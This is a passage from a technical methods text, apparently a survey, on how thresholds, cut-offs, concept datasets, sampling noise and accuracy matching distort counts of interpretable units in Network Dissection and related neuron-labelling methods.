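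La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, doubt that size is the explanation. They label units with short logical formulas, such as "black or blue or sky", and moved the threshold in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. For 100 randomly chosen units, colours again gained from wide ranges and objects from narrow ones. They give three reasons why larger active regions cannot account for this:

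- A larger region increases the overlap with small concepts as well as with large ones.
- Colours and objects have similar average segment areas, but respond to the threshold in opposite ways.
- Equally wide ranges at the top and at the bottom of a unit's activations produce different kinds of label.

They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

The point about segment areas is weak because the ceiling depends on a concept's share of all pixels, which is its typical segment area multiplied by how often it appears. The average colour occurs in 59,250 Broden images and the average object in 491, so even with equal segment areas, the colour would cover about 120 times as many pixels. The comparison of equally wide ranges is much better evidence, because the active regions are the same size and only the level of activation differs. Both explanations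 probably contribute, since a loose threshold raises the ceiling for colours and also lets in weaker, less specific activations.

Further results from La Rosa and colleagues support the second part. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five bands. In a ResNet18, the lowest band had a vague label, usually a union of colours, in 93% of units. Networks with random weights had the same vague labels in every band.

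The weaker activations still affect the network's predictions. Masking everything above the usual 0.5% threshold changed 12.9% of ResNet18's predictions, and masking any one of the five bands changed between 9.7% and 13.8%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a layer can therefore look uninterpretable at its highest activations and interpretable at lower ones. If a regulariser moved a unit's response to dogs from the top band to the one below, the count would fall even though the unit still responded to dogs. To detect such a shift, a researcher has to dissect both networks at several thresholds, such as 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and report the label categories as well as the totals.

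### Moving the overlap cut-off

Many units have scores close to 0.04. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues developed the method, lists 101 of 384 units in a conv3 layer as detectors, for 38 concepts. Nineteen of those detectors have the label "grass", "tree" or "sky", with scores from 0.04 to 0.09. A cut-off of 0.055 would remove nine of the nineteen without changing the unique count, since each of the three concepts has at least one unit above 0.055.

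Average scores are also close to the 0.04 cut-off. When La Rosa and colleagues scored each unit by its best single concept, the mean was 0.03 in AlexNet and 0.05 in ResNet18, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. If the scores of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, about 79 units would exceed 0.04. A regulariser that raised every score by 0.005 would increase the count by 30%, to about 103, even though the change would be too small to notice in any individual unit.

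Zhou and colleagues state that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but keeps the ranking of the networks stable, though they do not show the counts at other cut-offs. Their claim is plausible for comparisons between architectures, where ResNet has about twice as many unique object detectors as AlexNet. It may not hold for two versions of one architecture, whose counts may differ much less.

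In an invented example, two models have ten units each. In Model A, eight units score 0.05 and two score 0.02. In Model B, five score 0.12 and five score 0.03.

| Cut-off | Detectors in A | Detectors in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 5 |

A has more interpretable units at the standard cut-off of 0.04, but B has more at the cut-offs just below and just above it. An author who used 0.04 would report that B's training had made the network less interpretable, even though B's mean score is higher (0.075, against 0.044 for A).

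Other cut-offs are easy to try because each unit's best label does not depend on the cut-off. One list of labels and scores is enough to plot the number of detectors against the cut-off. The ranking of the two networks is the same at every cut-off unless their curves cross, in which case the author has to report where. The area under each curve equals the sum of that network's scores, here 0.44 for A and 0.75 for B, and can be used as a summary that needs no cut-off. The same method works for unique detectors if only the highest score among the units that share each label is used.

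A count based on formulas would also need a higher cut-off than one based on single concepts, because the same unit can score higher with a longer formula. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021), one unit's score rises from 0.049 with a single concept to 0.121, 0.157 and 0.169 as its formula gets longer. The unit barely passes a cut-off of 0.04 with one concept, but its score with the longest formula is about four times the cut-off.

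Makinwa and colleagues compared the overlap score with detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing a concept in which the unit is active somewhere on that concept. The overlap score was higher for a formula of three concepts than for a single concept in 99.8% of ResNet-18's units, but detection accuracy was higher for the single concept in 56% of them. The best description of many units therefore depends on which score is used. Neither score is simply right, because detection accuracy ignores activity outside the concept and the overlap score tends to be higher for longer formulas.

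### Units that are rarely active

The threshold rule works only if every unit has a top 0.5% of positions to select, and this condition can fail after the step that sets negative values to zero. A regulariser that makes units sparser, such as a penalty on activity, may leave some of them above zero at only 0.2% of positions. No threshold then has exactly 0.5% of positions above it, because 0.2% are above zero and all of them are above any negative value. A routine that looks up the 99.5th percentile will return zero.

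When a unit's threshold is zero, its score depends on whether the code counts pixels equal to the threshold as active. Zhou and colleagues define the threshold by the share of activations strictly above it, but their active region includes pixels equal to it. A threshold of zero therefore makes every pixel of every image active, and the unit's score for a concept equals the concept's share of the pixels. A colour that covers 20% of the pixels scores 0.20, which is higher than the scores of most real detectors.

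All units with this fault have the same active region, so they get the same label. If a sparsity penalty pushed 40 of a layer's 256 units below 0.5%, the code would report 40 detectors of one colour. The number of detectors could rise by up to 40, but the unique count could rise by at most one.

Code that uses "greater than" avoids this, but it also treats sparse units differently. Bilinear upsampling spreads small positive values around each active position. In image A of the earlier lamp example, lowering the threshold from 4 to zero would raise the number of active pixels from four to nine.

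A unit with a very small active region must also meet a stricter standard. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of pixels after upsampling, and 60% of its active area lies on a concept that covers 2% of pixels. It scores 0.029 and fails. An ordinary unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels passes for the same concept with only 19% of its active area on it. A regulariser that made units sparser and more specific could therefore lower the count.

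Researchers can fix this by recording the share of positions where each unit's activation is above zero, and reporting units active at fewer than 0.5% of positions separately. They can also test their code on an artificial unit that is always zero and another that is active at 0.1% of positions. Measuring activations before the step that removes negative values would get rid of the ties, but the top 0.5% for a rarely active unit would then include values that the network discards.

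Both networks should also be measured with the same version of the code. In January 2018 Bau and colleagues released a faster version, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, and its developers warn that its quicker upsampling gives slightly different results.

### Matches that arise by chance

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, a unit's best match can be an accident. If an unrelated concept has probability p of exceeding the cut-off for a given unit, and the concepts behave independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

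$$
1-(1-p)^{1197}
$$

For p = 0.0001 this is 11%, which would give about 29 false detectors in a layer of 256 units. For p = 0.001 it is 70%. The real value of p is hard to calculate. The average chance score is only about 0.004, but neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the scores vary much more than they would if every pixel were an independent observation. Scores vary most for concepts with few images.

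Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, show how much correcting for multiple tests can change the results. They compared the 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, with diagnostic codes in hospital records, and picked the best pair of neuron and code for each of four prediction tasks. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, two of the four pairs remained significant. The other two had corrected p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

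One of Knauer and Rodner's two measures ranks the neurons by how much they reveal about a code. The pair with a p-value of 1.00 had the highest possible value on this measure, but some neuron has to come first for every code, so a first place is not evidence by itself. Knauer and Rodner also caution that their p-values assume independent scores, which may not hold for related codes or for neurons in the same layer.

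For AlexNet conv5, a Bonferroni correction over 306,432 pairs would require a p-value below about 0.00000016 for a single pair. Estimating such a small number by simulation would take millions of runs. It is easier to repeat the whole search on data in which any match must be accidental:

1. Give each image the concept masks of another image from the same source collection.
2. Recompute all scores and keep the best one for each unit, exactly as in the real analysis.
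3. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
4. Compare each unit's real best score with its 100 accidental ones, and the real count of detectors with the accidental counts.

Suppose the baseline network has 80 detectors and an average of 12 after shuffling, while the regularised network has 70 and an average of 3. The excess over chance is 68 in the baseline network and 67 in the regularised one, so correcting for chance reduces the apparent loss from ten detectors to one.

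Shuffling the labels preserves the size of the active regions and the size, shape and position of the concepts. Sky masks are still at the top after shuffling, so a unit that is active along the upper edge of every image will match "sky" about as well as before. The shuffle reveals matches that come from size, position or the number of concepts searched. It cannot show whether training produced a real match, because a unit with random weights can also respond to a colour.

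For that question, the comparison is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Its count shows what the architecture, the images and the scoring rule produce without learning. La Rosa and colleagues, for example, found vague colour labels in untrained networks. In a regulariser comparison, each network should have its own untrained version, because adding batch normalisation changes the activations even before training. Randomly rotating the trained units gives another baseline, which tests whether the matches depend on looking at single units.

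La Rosa and colleagues describe another approach, a variant of the score that subtracts from each image's overlap the amount expected if the active pixels were scattered at random. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 10 are active, 30 belong to the concept, and 5 do both. An overlap of 3 pixels would be expected by chance, so the corrected overlap is 2. The image's score falls from 5/35, or 0.143, to 2/35, or 0.057.

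The full correction reduces the score to zero when a label covers a whole image, because every active pixel then lies on the label, exactly as chance predicts. Broden's scene and texture labels cover whole images, so the correction would erase the extra texture detectors that Bau and colleagues found in the network without dropout. The corrected score can accompany the ordinary score but should not replace it.

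### Repeated draws as a unit of noise

Shuffling estimates how many matches are accidental, but not how much a count would change with a different sample of inputs. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses both in one procedure. It measures how the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to 188 elements of Python, such as the for loop.

For each element, Wilam generates one set of prompts that contain it and another in which the same word appears in a different role, such as inside a comment. A neuron's entry in the profile is its average response to the first set minus its average response to the second, divided by the spread of its responses to ordinary code. All other properties of the prompts, such as variable names and length, vary as they do in a large collection of Python files.

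Wilam draws all the prompts twice. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the noise unit:

$$
d = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos\theta)}
$$

Here cos θ is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. Its median was 0.986, which gives a distance of 0.17. Wilam then expresses the difference between any two profiles, such as those from two stages of training, as a multiple of this distance.

A profile should be interpreted only if it passes two null tests. One shuffles the labels of the two prompt sets, and the other compares two halves of the same set. To pass, the real profile must exceed the 95th percentile of each null. Wilam ran these tests on 31 of the 188 elements, and all 31 passed. The real profile was typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times that for split halves. Seven further checks limit the conclusions but don't determine whether to continue.

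Some of those checks and comparisons matter for any choice of threshold. When Wilam changed the proportions of the prompts' other properties, the profile typically moved by 2.34 noise units, more than twice as far as when the prompts were redrawn. Coarser definitions of a neuron's ordinary spread changed which neurons made the list, and the lists typically overlapped by 73% to 87%. Over training, the raw size of the response fell for 148 of 169 elements, but its size in units of ordinary spread rose for 144, because the ordinary spread had shrunk. A comparison of regularisers could go wrong in the same way if it scaled each unit by its own spread.

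The procedure lists the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. That is the same number in every version of the model, so the count can't be used to compare networks. The practice of measuring twice before interpreting a difference still applies to Network Dissection.

To estimate how much the choice of images affects the counts, a researcher can split the concept dataset at random into two halves and dissect each network on both, resetting the activation thresholds each time. Suppose the baseline has 70 detectors on one half and 66 on the other, and the regularised network has 60 and 58. The averages differ by 9, a little over twice the largest change between halves, which is 4. Using several random splits would give a steadier estimate.

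Wilam found that the noise unit was too small to serve as a margin of error, because both draws used the same few basic patterns for each Python element and varied only the surroundings. Two halves of Broden have a similar weakness. Their photographs differ, but they share the same source collections and list of concepts, so their disagreement does not show how the count would change with different collections or a different list.

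## Choosing the concepts and the images

Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has labelled in the images it uses. Most researchers take the concepts and images from the Broden dataset and use the same ones for every network in a comparison. The comparison can still be unfair, because a regulariser may move units towards concepts that the dataset covers especially well or badly.

### The six categories of Broden

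Zhou and colleagues give these figures for the categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The concepts add up to 1,376, more than Broden's total of 1,197, probably because some labels belong to more than one category.

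Objects could add up to 584 to the unique detector count, but textures only 47. Suppose two models have 100 detectors each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 80 | 40 |
| Different objects | 50 | 32 |
| Texture detectors | 20 | 60 |
| Different textures | 15 | 25 |
| Unique detector count | 65 | 57 |

Model B has as many matching units as Model A, but those units match 12% fewer distinct concepts. Bau and colleagues saw a shift in this direction, from objects to textures, when they removed dropout.

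Some fall is likely just because there are fewer texture labels to share. If n units each picked one of K labels at random, the expected number of different labels would be

$$
K\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right)
$$

For Model A, the formula gives 75 objects and 16 textures, or 91 in total. For Model B, it gives 39 objects and 34 textures, or 73 in total. The total is 18 lower for Model B even though the formula assumes that units in both models get their labels at random. Real units do not get their labels at random, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

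The people who built the source collection chose how many texture labels to use. With finer labels, Model A's 20 texture units might cover 18 textures and Model B's 60 might cover 40. The unique counts would then be 68 and 72, and Model B would be ahead.

### Units that fit no label

Zhou and colleagues list several biases of their method. A unit may detect something that is missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room, or something finer than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Its activation map may be a few pixels out of place after upsampling, because a unit is not always centred in its receptive field (the part of the image that affects it). The method also misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly.

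A unit that detects a fine-grained concept can score much lower, and go uncounted, if the dataset labels only a broader concept. Suppose chairs cover 2% of pixels and stool legs, which are part of them, cover 0.1%. A unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, including three quarters of the stool-leg pixels but no other part of a chair. Its score for "stool leg" would be 0.143, well above the cut-off. If the dataset labels only "chair", the unit's score is 0.031 and it does not count.

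Misalignment lowers scores most for small concepts. If an active region and an object are both squares of 20 by 20 pixels and coincide exactly, shifting one of them by four pixels both horizontally and vertically lowers the score from 1 to 0.47. For squares of 8 by 8 pixels, the same shift lowers it to 0.14. Two networks with the same architecture should have similar misalignments, but if a regulariser moved units from whole objects to small parts, misalignment would lower those units' scores more.

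Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some concepts that people do not use, such as texture patterns that help to predict a class but mean nothing to a person. A list of labels for human concepts would miss these, however long it was.

In the human check of AlexNet's conv5, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels overall. Zhou and colleagues also give the results by category:

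| Category | Units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

People had little trouble describing the texture units, so the low figure for their automatic labels reflects a problem with the concept list or the scoring, not the units. The 39% is a rough estimate because there were only 23 texture units, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

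### Training images and concept images

Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places than in networks trained on ImageNet. Their explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so detecting many of them helps a network classify scenes.

Broden's make-up may also favor networks trained on Places. All its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes, so these networks are tested on images much like the ones they learned from. Networks trained on ImageNet have many units for distinctions that Broden may not label. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs in one layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, some specific to the fur of particular dogs. If the only suitable label is "dog", those units together add one to the unique count.

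Zhou and colleagues also trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on Places. The number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising, and one unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When they instead went from Places to ImageNet, the number slowly fell. Both explanations predict these results, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

In a regulariser comparison, both networks are trained on the same images, which removes most of this bias. The bias can return if the regulariser changes how specific the units are. If general dog units became units for single breeds, they would score lower for "dog", and some could drop below the cut-off.

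### One network, two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two datasets from Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to dissect the same ResNet18, which was trained on Places. In the penultimate layer, 123 units exceeded the cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. Of these, 60 had very different labels on the two datasets according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix.

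In their full list of labels, the 123 units have at least 57 different labels on ADE20k but only 45 on Pascal, a fall of about a fifth without any retraining of the network. Seven of the units are labelled "pool table" on ADE20k but have seven different labels on Pascal, including "horse", "food" and "airplane". Eleven units labelled "bus" on Pascal have nine different labels on ADE20k.

One possible explanation is that these units are polysemantic and each dataset brings out a different one of their concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this and found that only 7 of the 69 units exceeded 0.04 for both labels. That number may be too low, because the datasets use different names for the same thing. Unit 47, for example, is labeled "pool table" on ADE20k, with a score of 0.135, and "airplane" on Pascal. Its score for "airplane" on ADE20k is zero, but ADE20k uses the label "plane" for aircraft.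 The unit's score for "plane" could be anything up to 0.135.

Language models show a similar effect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

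Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. The annotators therefore did not simply imagine the patterns, but most neurons did not show the same pattern in all four collections. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns across them on average.

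Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, whatever the direction represents. They also tested whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Some neurons do have a consistent meaning, but identifying them requires more than one collection.

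Network Dissection is less prone to this problem than interpreting a unit from ten examples, because its score covers the whole dataset, but the ResNet18 results show that the problem can still affect it.

### Redrawing the images

Even with the dataset fixed, a different sample of images would give somewhat different labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on the error. They treat each image as one observation, in which the unit is either active or not and the concept is either present or not. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured overlap score of every concept in a list of size |C| is within r of its true value, where

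$$
r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

and n is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. For Broden's 1,197 concepts, a δ of 0.05 and an n of 500, r is 0.104. Halving the list of concepts lowers it only to 0.100, but doubling n lowers it to 0.073. More images therefore help much more than fewer concepts.

The formula covers the worst case for all concepts at once. For a single concept with a true score of 0.04, the ordinary standard error at n = 500 is about 0.009, which is still large enough to move many units across the cut-off.

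Yan and colleagues also propose using the bootstrap as a check. It draws images from the dataset at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then labels the unit again. This is repeated 100 times. Suppose a unit is labeled "dog" in 70 samples, "cat" in 20, "horse" in 6 and something else in 4. The method adds labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until they cover at least 95 samples, so the set here is dog, cat and horse. In a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which uses a vision-language model in place of human labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that using the concept's location in the image helps. But the bootstrap, like a comparison of two halves of Broden, cannot reveal the kind of change that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between datasets.

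The noise may also differ between the two networks in a comparison. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares language models whose weights are mostly zero with dense ones, scoring single weights instead of units. When new texts were drawn, 85% to 90% of the spread in scores persisted in the sparse models, but barely half did in a pretrained dense model. Correcting for this noise widened the sparse models' lead.

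Noise can raise a count because each unit is judged by its highest-scoring concept. Suppose ten concepts all have a true score of 0.03 for some unit. If the measured scores vary independently around 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.003, the highest of the ten will average about 0.035, and the unit will usually fail. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest will average about 0.045, and the unit will usually pass. A regulariser that made units respond more consistently could therefore lower the count by removing chance matches.

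van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter for sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of many features, of which only a few are active at once. One language model writes an explanation of each feature, and another tests how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity. van der Ben and colleagues changed the text collection, the draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations and their wording. For every score they tested, these choices together caused more variance than the design of the autoencoder. In one case, a new draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

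Average scores varied less across text collections than the scores of individual features did. On one model, the average for one type of score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. For another type of score, the top ten features on two collections of general web text overlapped less than they would by chance.

This harms a comparison of totals less than it might seem, because errors that affect each feature separately tend to cancel in an average, though errors that move all features together do not. For one score, the average ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, and such a shift could affect one model more than the other. A count can also stay the same while the units that make it up change.

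### Measures without a concept list

Some methods avoid labels by testing whether people can predict what a unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for 767 units from nine vision models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. A unit's interpretability score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. The study collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

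With natural images as examples, all nine models scored around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the others beat GoogLeNet, the oldest, although Network Dissection had ranked ResNet and DenseNet above it.

Both results can be true. Network Dissection counted the different concepts in the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over single units from many layers. Suppose one network has 1,000 units covering 60 concepts and another has 2,000 units covering 80, and people predict the average unit equally well in both. The larger network has the higher unique count, but the averages are the same. Units that have no label in Broden, such as a detector for the corner of a room, can also score well on the prediction task. The task does not measure variety, so 84 identical dog detectors would get an excellent score.

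The easy version of the task also tests only the extremes of a unit's activity, because the two new images had the highest and lowest activations in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even with images from the 99th percentile, and the units that people had found easiest to predict did not always remain the easiest. The similar scores in the easy version may therefore hide differences at ordinary levels of activity.

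The choice of example images even affected whether a training method appeared to make units easier to interpret. One of the nine models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to fool the network. Participants did significantly better on this model than on the ordinary ResNet-50 when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate a unit, but not when they were natural images.

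The study tested about 84 units per model, too few to detect small effects of a regulariser. If unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two models' mean scores would have a standard error of 0.023, so the difference would need to be about 0.05 to stand out. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost around $25,000.

Scores based on embeddings, such as the clarity score of Dreyer and colleagues, require fewer resources, but they depend on the assumption that the pretrained model gives similar vectors to images that people find similar. Dreyer and colleagues found that agreement with people's judgments varied between pretrained models and was better for more recent CLIP models.

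Scoring clarity by the similarity of a pretrained model's image vectors can bring back the bias between categories. A unit that responds to anything red would have top images of cars, flowers and dresses. If the pretrained model represents kinds of object more strongly than colours, those images get dissimilar vectors and the unit gets a low clarity score, although a person would understand it at once. A regulariser that moved units from objects to colours could then lower clarity without making the units harder to understand. Researchers can test for this by repeating the scoring with a second pretrained model.

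Scores from language models that judge written explanations require a different check. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests in which a model decides whether the marked words in a text fit the explanation of a feature. The software had usually cropped the positive examples to centre the strongest activation. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre word was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 on marks that Chen reconstructed, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen recommends reporting the best rule of this kind next to every score.

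### Recounting with other concepts

Anyone who has stored every unit's overlap score with every concept can recount the interpretable units by category without running the networks again. There are two ways to recount them, and they measure different things.

Sorting the existing labels by category shows whether the mix has changed. By this count, Model A has 80 object detectors and Model B has 40. Relabeling each unit using only object concepts shows whether the object matches have disappeared or were just outscored by texture matches. Suppose 30 of Model B's 60 texture units also score above 0.04 for some object. Model B then has 70 object detectors, and most of the apparent loss is gone. Model A's count could also rise, so both models need the recount.

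Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images similar to the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several different collections. A researcher can do both by using the most similar dataset for the main count and a less similar one to check whether the networks rank in the same order. The second dataset requires a new run with new activation thresholds. The researcher should first merge synonyms such as "plane" and "airplane".

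Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how closely ADE20k and Pascal match Places. They kept the ResNet18's features but retrained its last layer on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20k is the closer match.

The third check is to split the concept list into random halves, dividing each category equally, and to find every unit's best label within each half. For Models A and B, one split might give:

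| Concept list | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 65 | 57 | 8 |
| First half | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| Second half | 35 | 34 | 1 |

The counts for the two halves must add up to at least the full count, because every label that wins on the full list also wins in its own half. They usually add up to more, since a unit can have one label in each half. A smaller sum means the code has an error.

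One split is weak evidence, but the stored scores make it easy to run 100. If Model A leads in both halves of nearly every split, its lead does not depend on a few labels. If the leader often changes, the choice of concepts could have decided the result. The halves keep Broden's proportions, with about 12 objects for every texture, so only the recount by category, not this check, can detect a bias towards objects.

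## Matching models on accuracy, training and random seed

Two networks with the same architecture, training images and concept list can still differ in ways other than the regulariser. One may be more accurate or have learned faster, and each started from its own random weights. Any of these differences can change the number of detectors.

### Accuracy in the published comparisons

The networks in the AlexNet experiments had similar but not equal accuracy. The figures below for the 2017 experiment come from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, and those for the 2018 experiment come from Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

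| Experiment | Network | Accuracy | Detectors compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Repeats of the baseline | 50.0% | similar |
| 2017 | No dropout | 49.2% | fewer for objects, more for textures |
| 2017 | Batch normalisation | 50.5% | fewer |
| 2018 | Channel dropout on conv5 | about 2 points below the baseline | far fewer |

In both dropout comparisons, the less accurate network had fewer object detectors or fewer interpretable units. That network had less dropout in the 2017 comparison and more dropout in the 2018 one. Both results would follow if networks that learn their task less well end up with fewer units that match objects, and neither experiment rules this out.

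Batch normalisation does not fit that explanation, because its network was the most accurate of the 2017 group and still had fewer detectors. If detectors increase with accuracy, the extra half point should have added a few, so the real effect of batch normalisation would be slightly larger than the observed fall. If detectors decrease with accuracy, accuracy might explain some of the batch normalisation result but not the dropout results, so no single relationship between accuracy and detectors accounts for all three.

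Accuracy also doesn't determine the number of interpretable units. The random rotation removed 80% of conv5's unique detectors, but the network could still make exactly the same predictions. Tripling the layer's width added many detectors with little change in accuracy.

### Two questions about accuracy

Whether to compare only networks with equal accuracy depends on why their accuracies differ. If a researcher tuned the learning rate for only one network, the resulting difference in accuracy is a confound and should be removed. If the regulariser changed the accuracy, it may affect the units partly through that change, and holding accuracy fixed would then remove part of the effect. Similarly, comparing fertilised and unfertilised plants of equal height would leave out any extra fruit that fertiliser produces by making plants taller.

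To measure how adding a regulariser alone changes the count of interpretable units, a researcher needs to train both networks with the same recipe and stopping rule, and report their accuracies without correcting for them. The same recipe can still favour one network, since batch-normalised networks, for example, can use much higher learning rates than ordinary ones. Tuning each network separately, with an equal number of trials, would answer the slightly different question of how the counts compare when each method is at its best.

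Someone else might want to know whether the regulariser changes the count by more than its effect on accuracy would predict. For this, the researcher saves copies of both networks during training, called checkpoints, and compares those with equal accuracy. Invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be:

| Iterations | Baseline accuracy | Baseline unique detectors | Regularised accuracy | Regularised unique detectors |
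|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40% | 30 | 36% | 24 |
| 100,000 | 45% | 42 | 42% | 35 |
| 200,000 | 48% | 50 | 45% | 42 |
| 300,000 | 50% | 55 | 48% | 50 |

The regularised network finishes training with 50 unique detectors, five fewer than the unregularised network. But both networks have 50 at 48% accuracy and 42 at 45%. The regulariser slowed learning, which accounts for the entire difference. If the regularised network had finished with 44 unique detectors, it would have had 11 fewer than the unregularised network, and only five of those 11 would be associated with its lower accuracy.

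Plotting the count against accuracy for every checkpoint is better than matching models at a single accuracy. If one network's curve is higher throughout, the result does not depend on which accuracy the researcher chose. The baseline's curve also gives a rough estimate of how much the count changes with accuracy. Between 48% and 50%, the invented baseline gains 2.5 unique detectors per percentage point, so a gap of 0.8 points would correspond to two unique detectors and a gap of 2 points to five. With real checkpoints, the same calculation could show whether lower accuracy plausibly explains the large drop under channel dropout.

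Choosing checkpoints with matching validation accuracy replaces a difference in accuracy with a difference in training time. A network that overfits can also reach the same validation accuracy twice. For example, a network without dropout might peak at 50% after 150,000 iterations and fall to 49.2% by 300,000. It also had 49.2% before the peak, perhaps with a different count of interpretable units. Accuracy on the training images distinguishes the two checkpoints because it usually continues to rise.

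Two networks with the same overall accuracy can also differ in which scenes they classify well. If both score 50% but one is better at bedrooms and hotel rooms, bed detectors are likely to be more useful to that network. Reporting accuracy by category alongside the overall figure would show such differences.

### Training length

Zhou, Bau and colleagues dissected their baseline AlexNet at many points during training. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 at about 10,000 iterations, which is just over one pass through the 2.4 million training images at 256 images per iteration. The full 300,000 iterations are 32 passes. Some units settled earlier, including one that was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Others changed their label, including two that first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes.

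A regulariser that speeds up or slows down learning therefore shifts the count at any fixed stopping point, by an amount that depends on where that point is. In the invented table, the regularised network is eight unique detectors behind at 200,000 iterations and five behind at 300,000.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units go through a texture or material stage before they become object detectors. This counts against the idea that the extra texture detectors in the network trained without dropout were unfinished object detectors.

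Clarity, the score based on how similar a unit's top images are, shows how much the stopping point can matter for batch normalisation. Dreyer and colleagues trained their networks for up to 400 epochs (passes through the training data) on a small subset of ImageNet and recorded the scores along the way:

| Epoch | VGG-13 | VGG-13 with batch normalisation | Difference | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
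| 39 | 42.2 | 36.4 | 5.8 | 45.7 |
| 119 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 7.6 | 44.7 |
| 199 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 8.2 | 43.8 |
| 319 | 42.6 | 33.9 | 8.7 | 43.4 |

The measured effect of batch normalisation grows from 5.8 points if training stops at epoch 39 to 8.7 if it stops at epoch 319, because the plain network hardly changes while the batch-normalised one continues to lose clarity.

ResNet50's clarity fluctuated more, from 51.2 at epoch 39 to 43.5 at epoch 79 and 47.3 at epoch 119. A single checkpoint can therefore be unrepresentative, so averaging a few neighbouring ones is safer.

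Dreyer and colleagues take the general decline in clarity as a sign that the networks form more complex concepts with longer training. But on the full ImageNet dataset, they found that ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained and more accurate version of ResNet50, had clearer units than the original. They suggest that networks are more likely to overfit when trained on the small subset and to generalise when trained on all of ImageNet, but they did not test this. The effect of longer training on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

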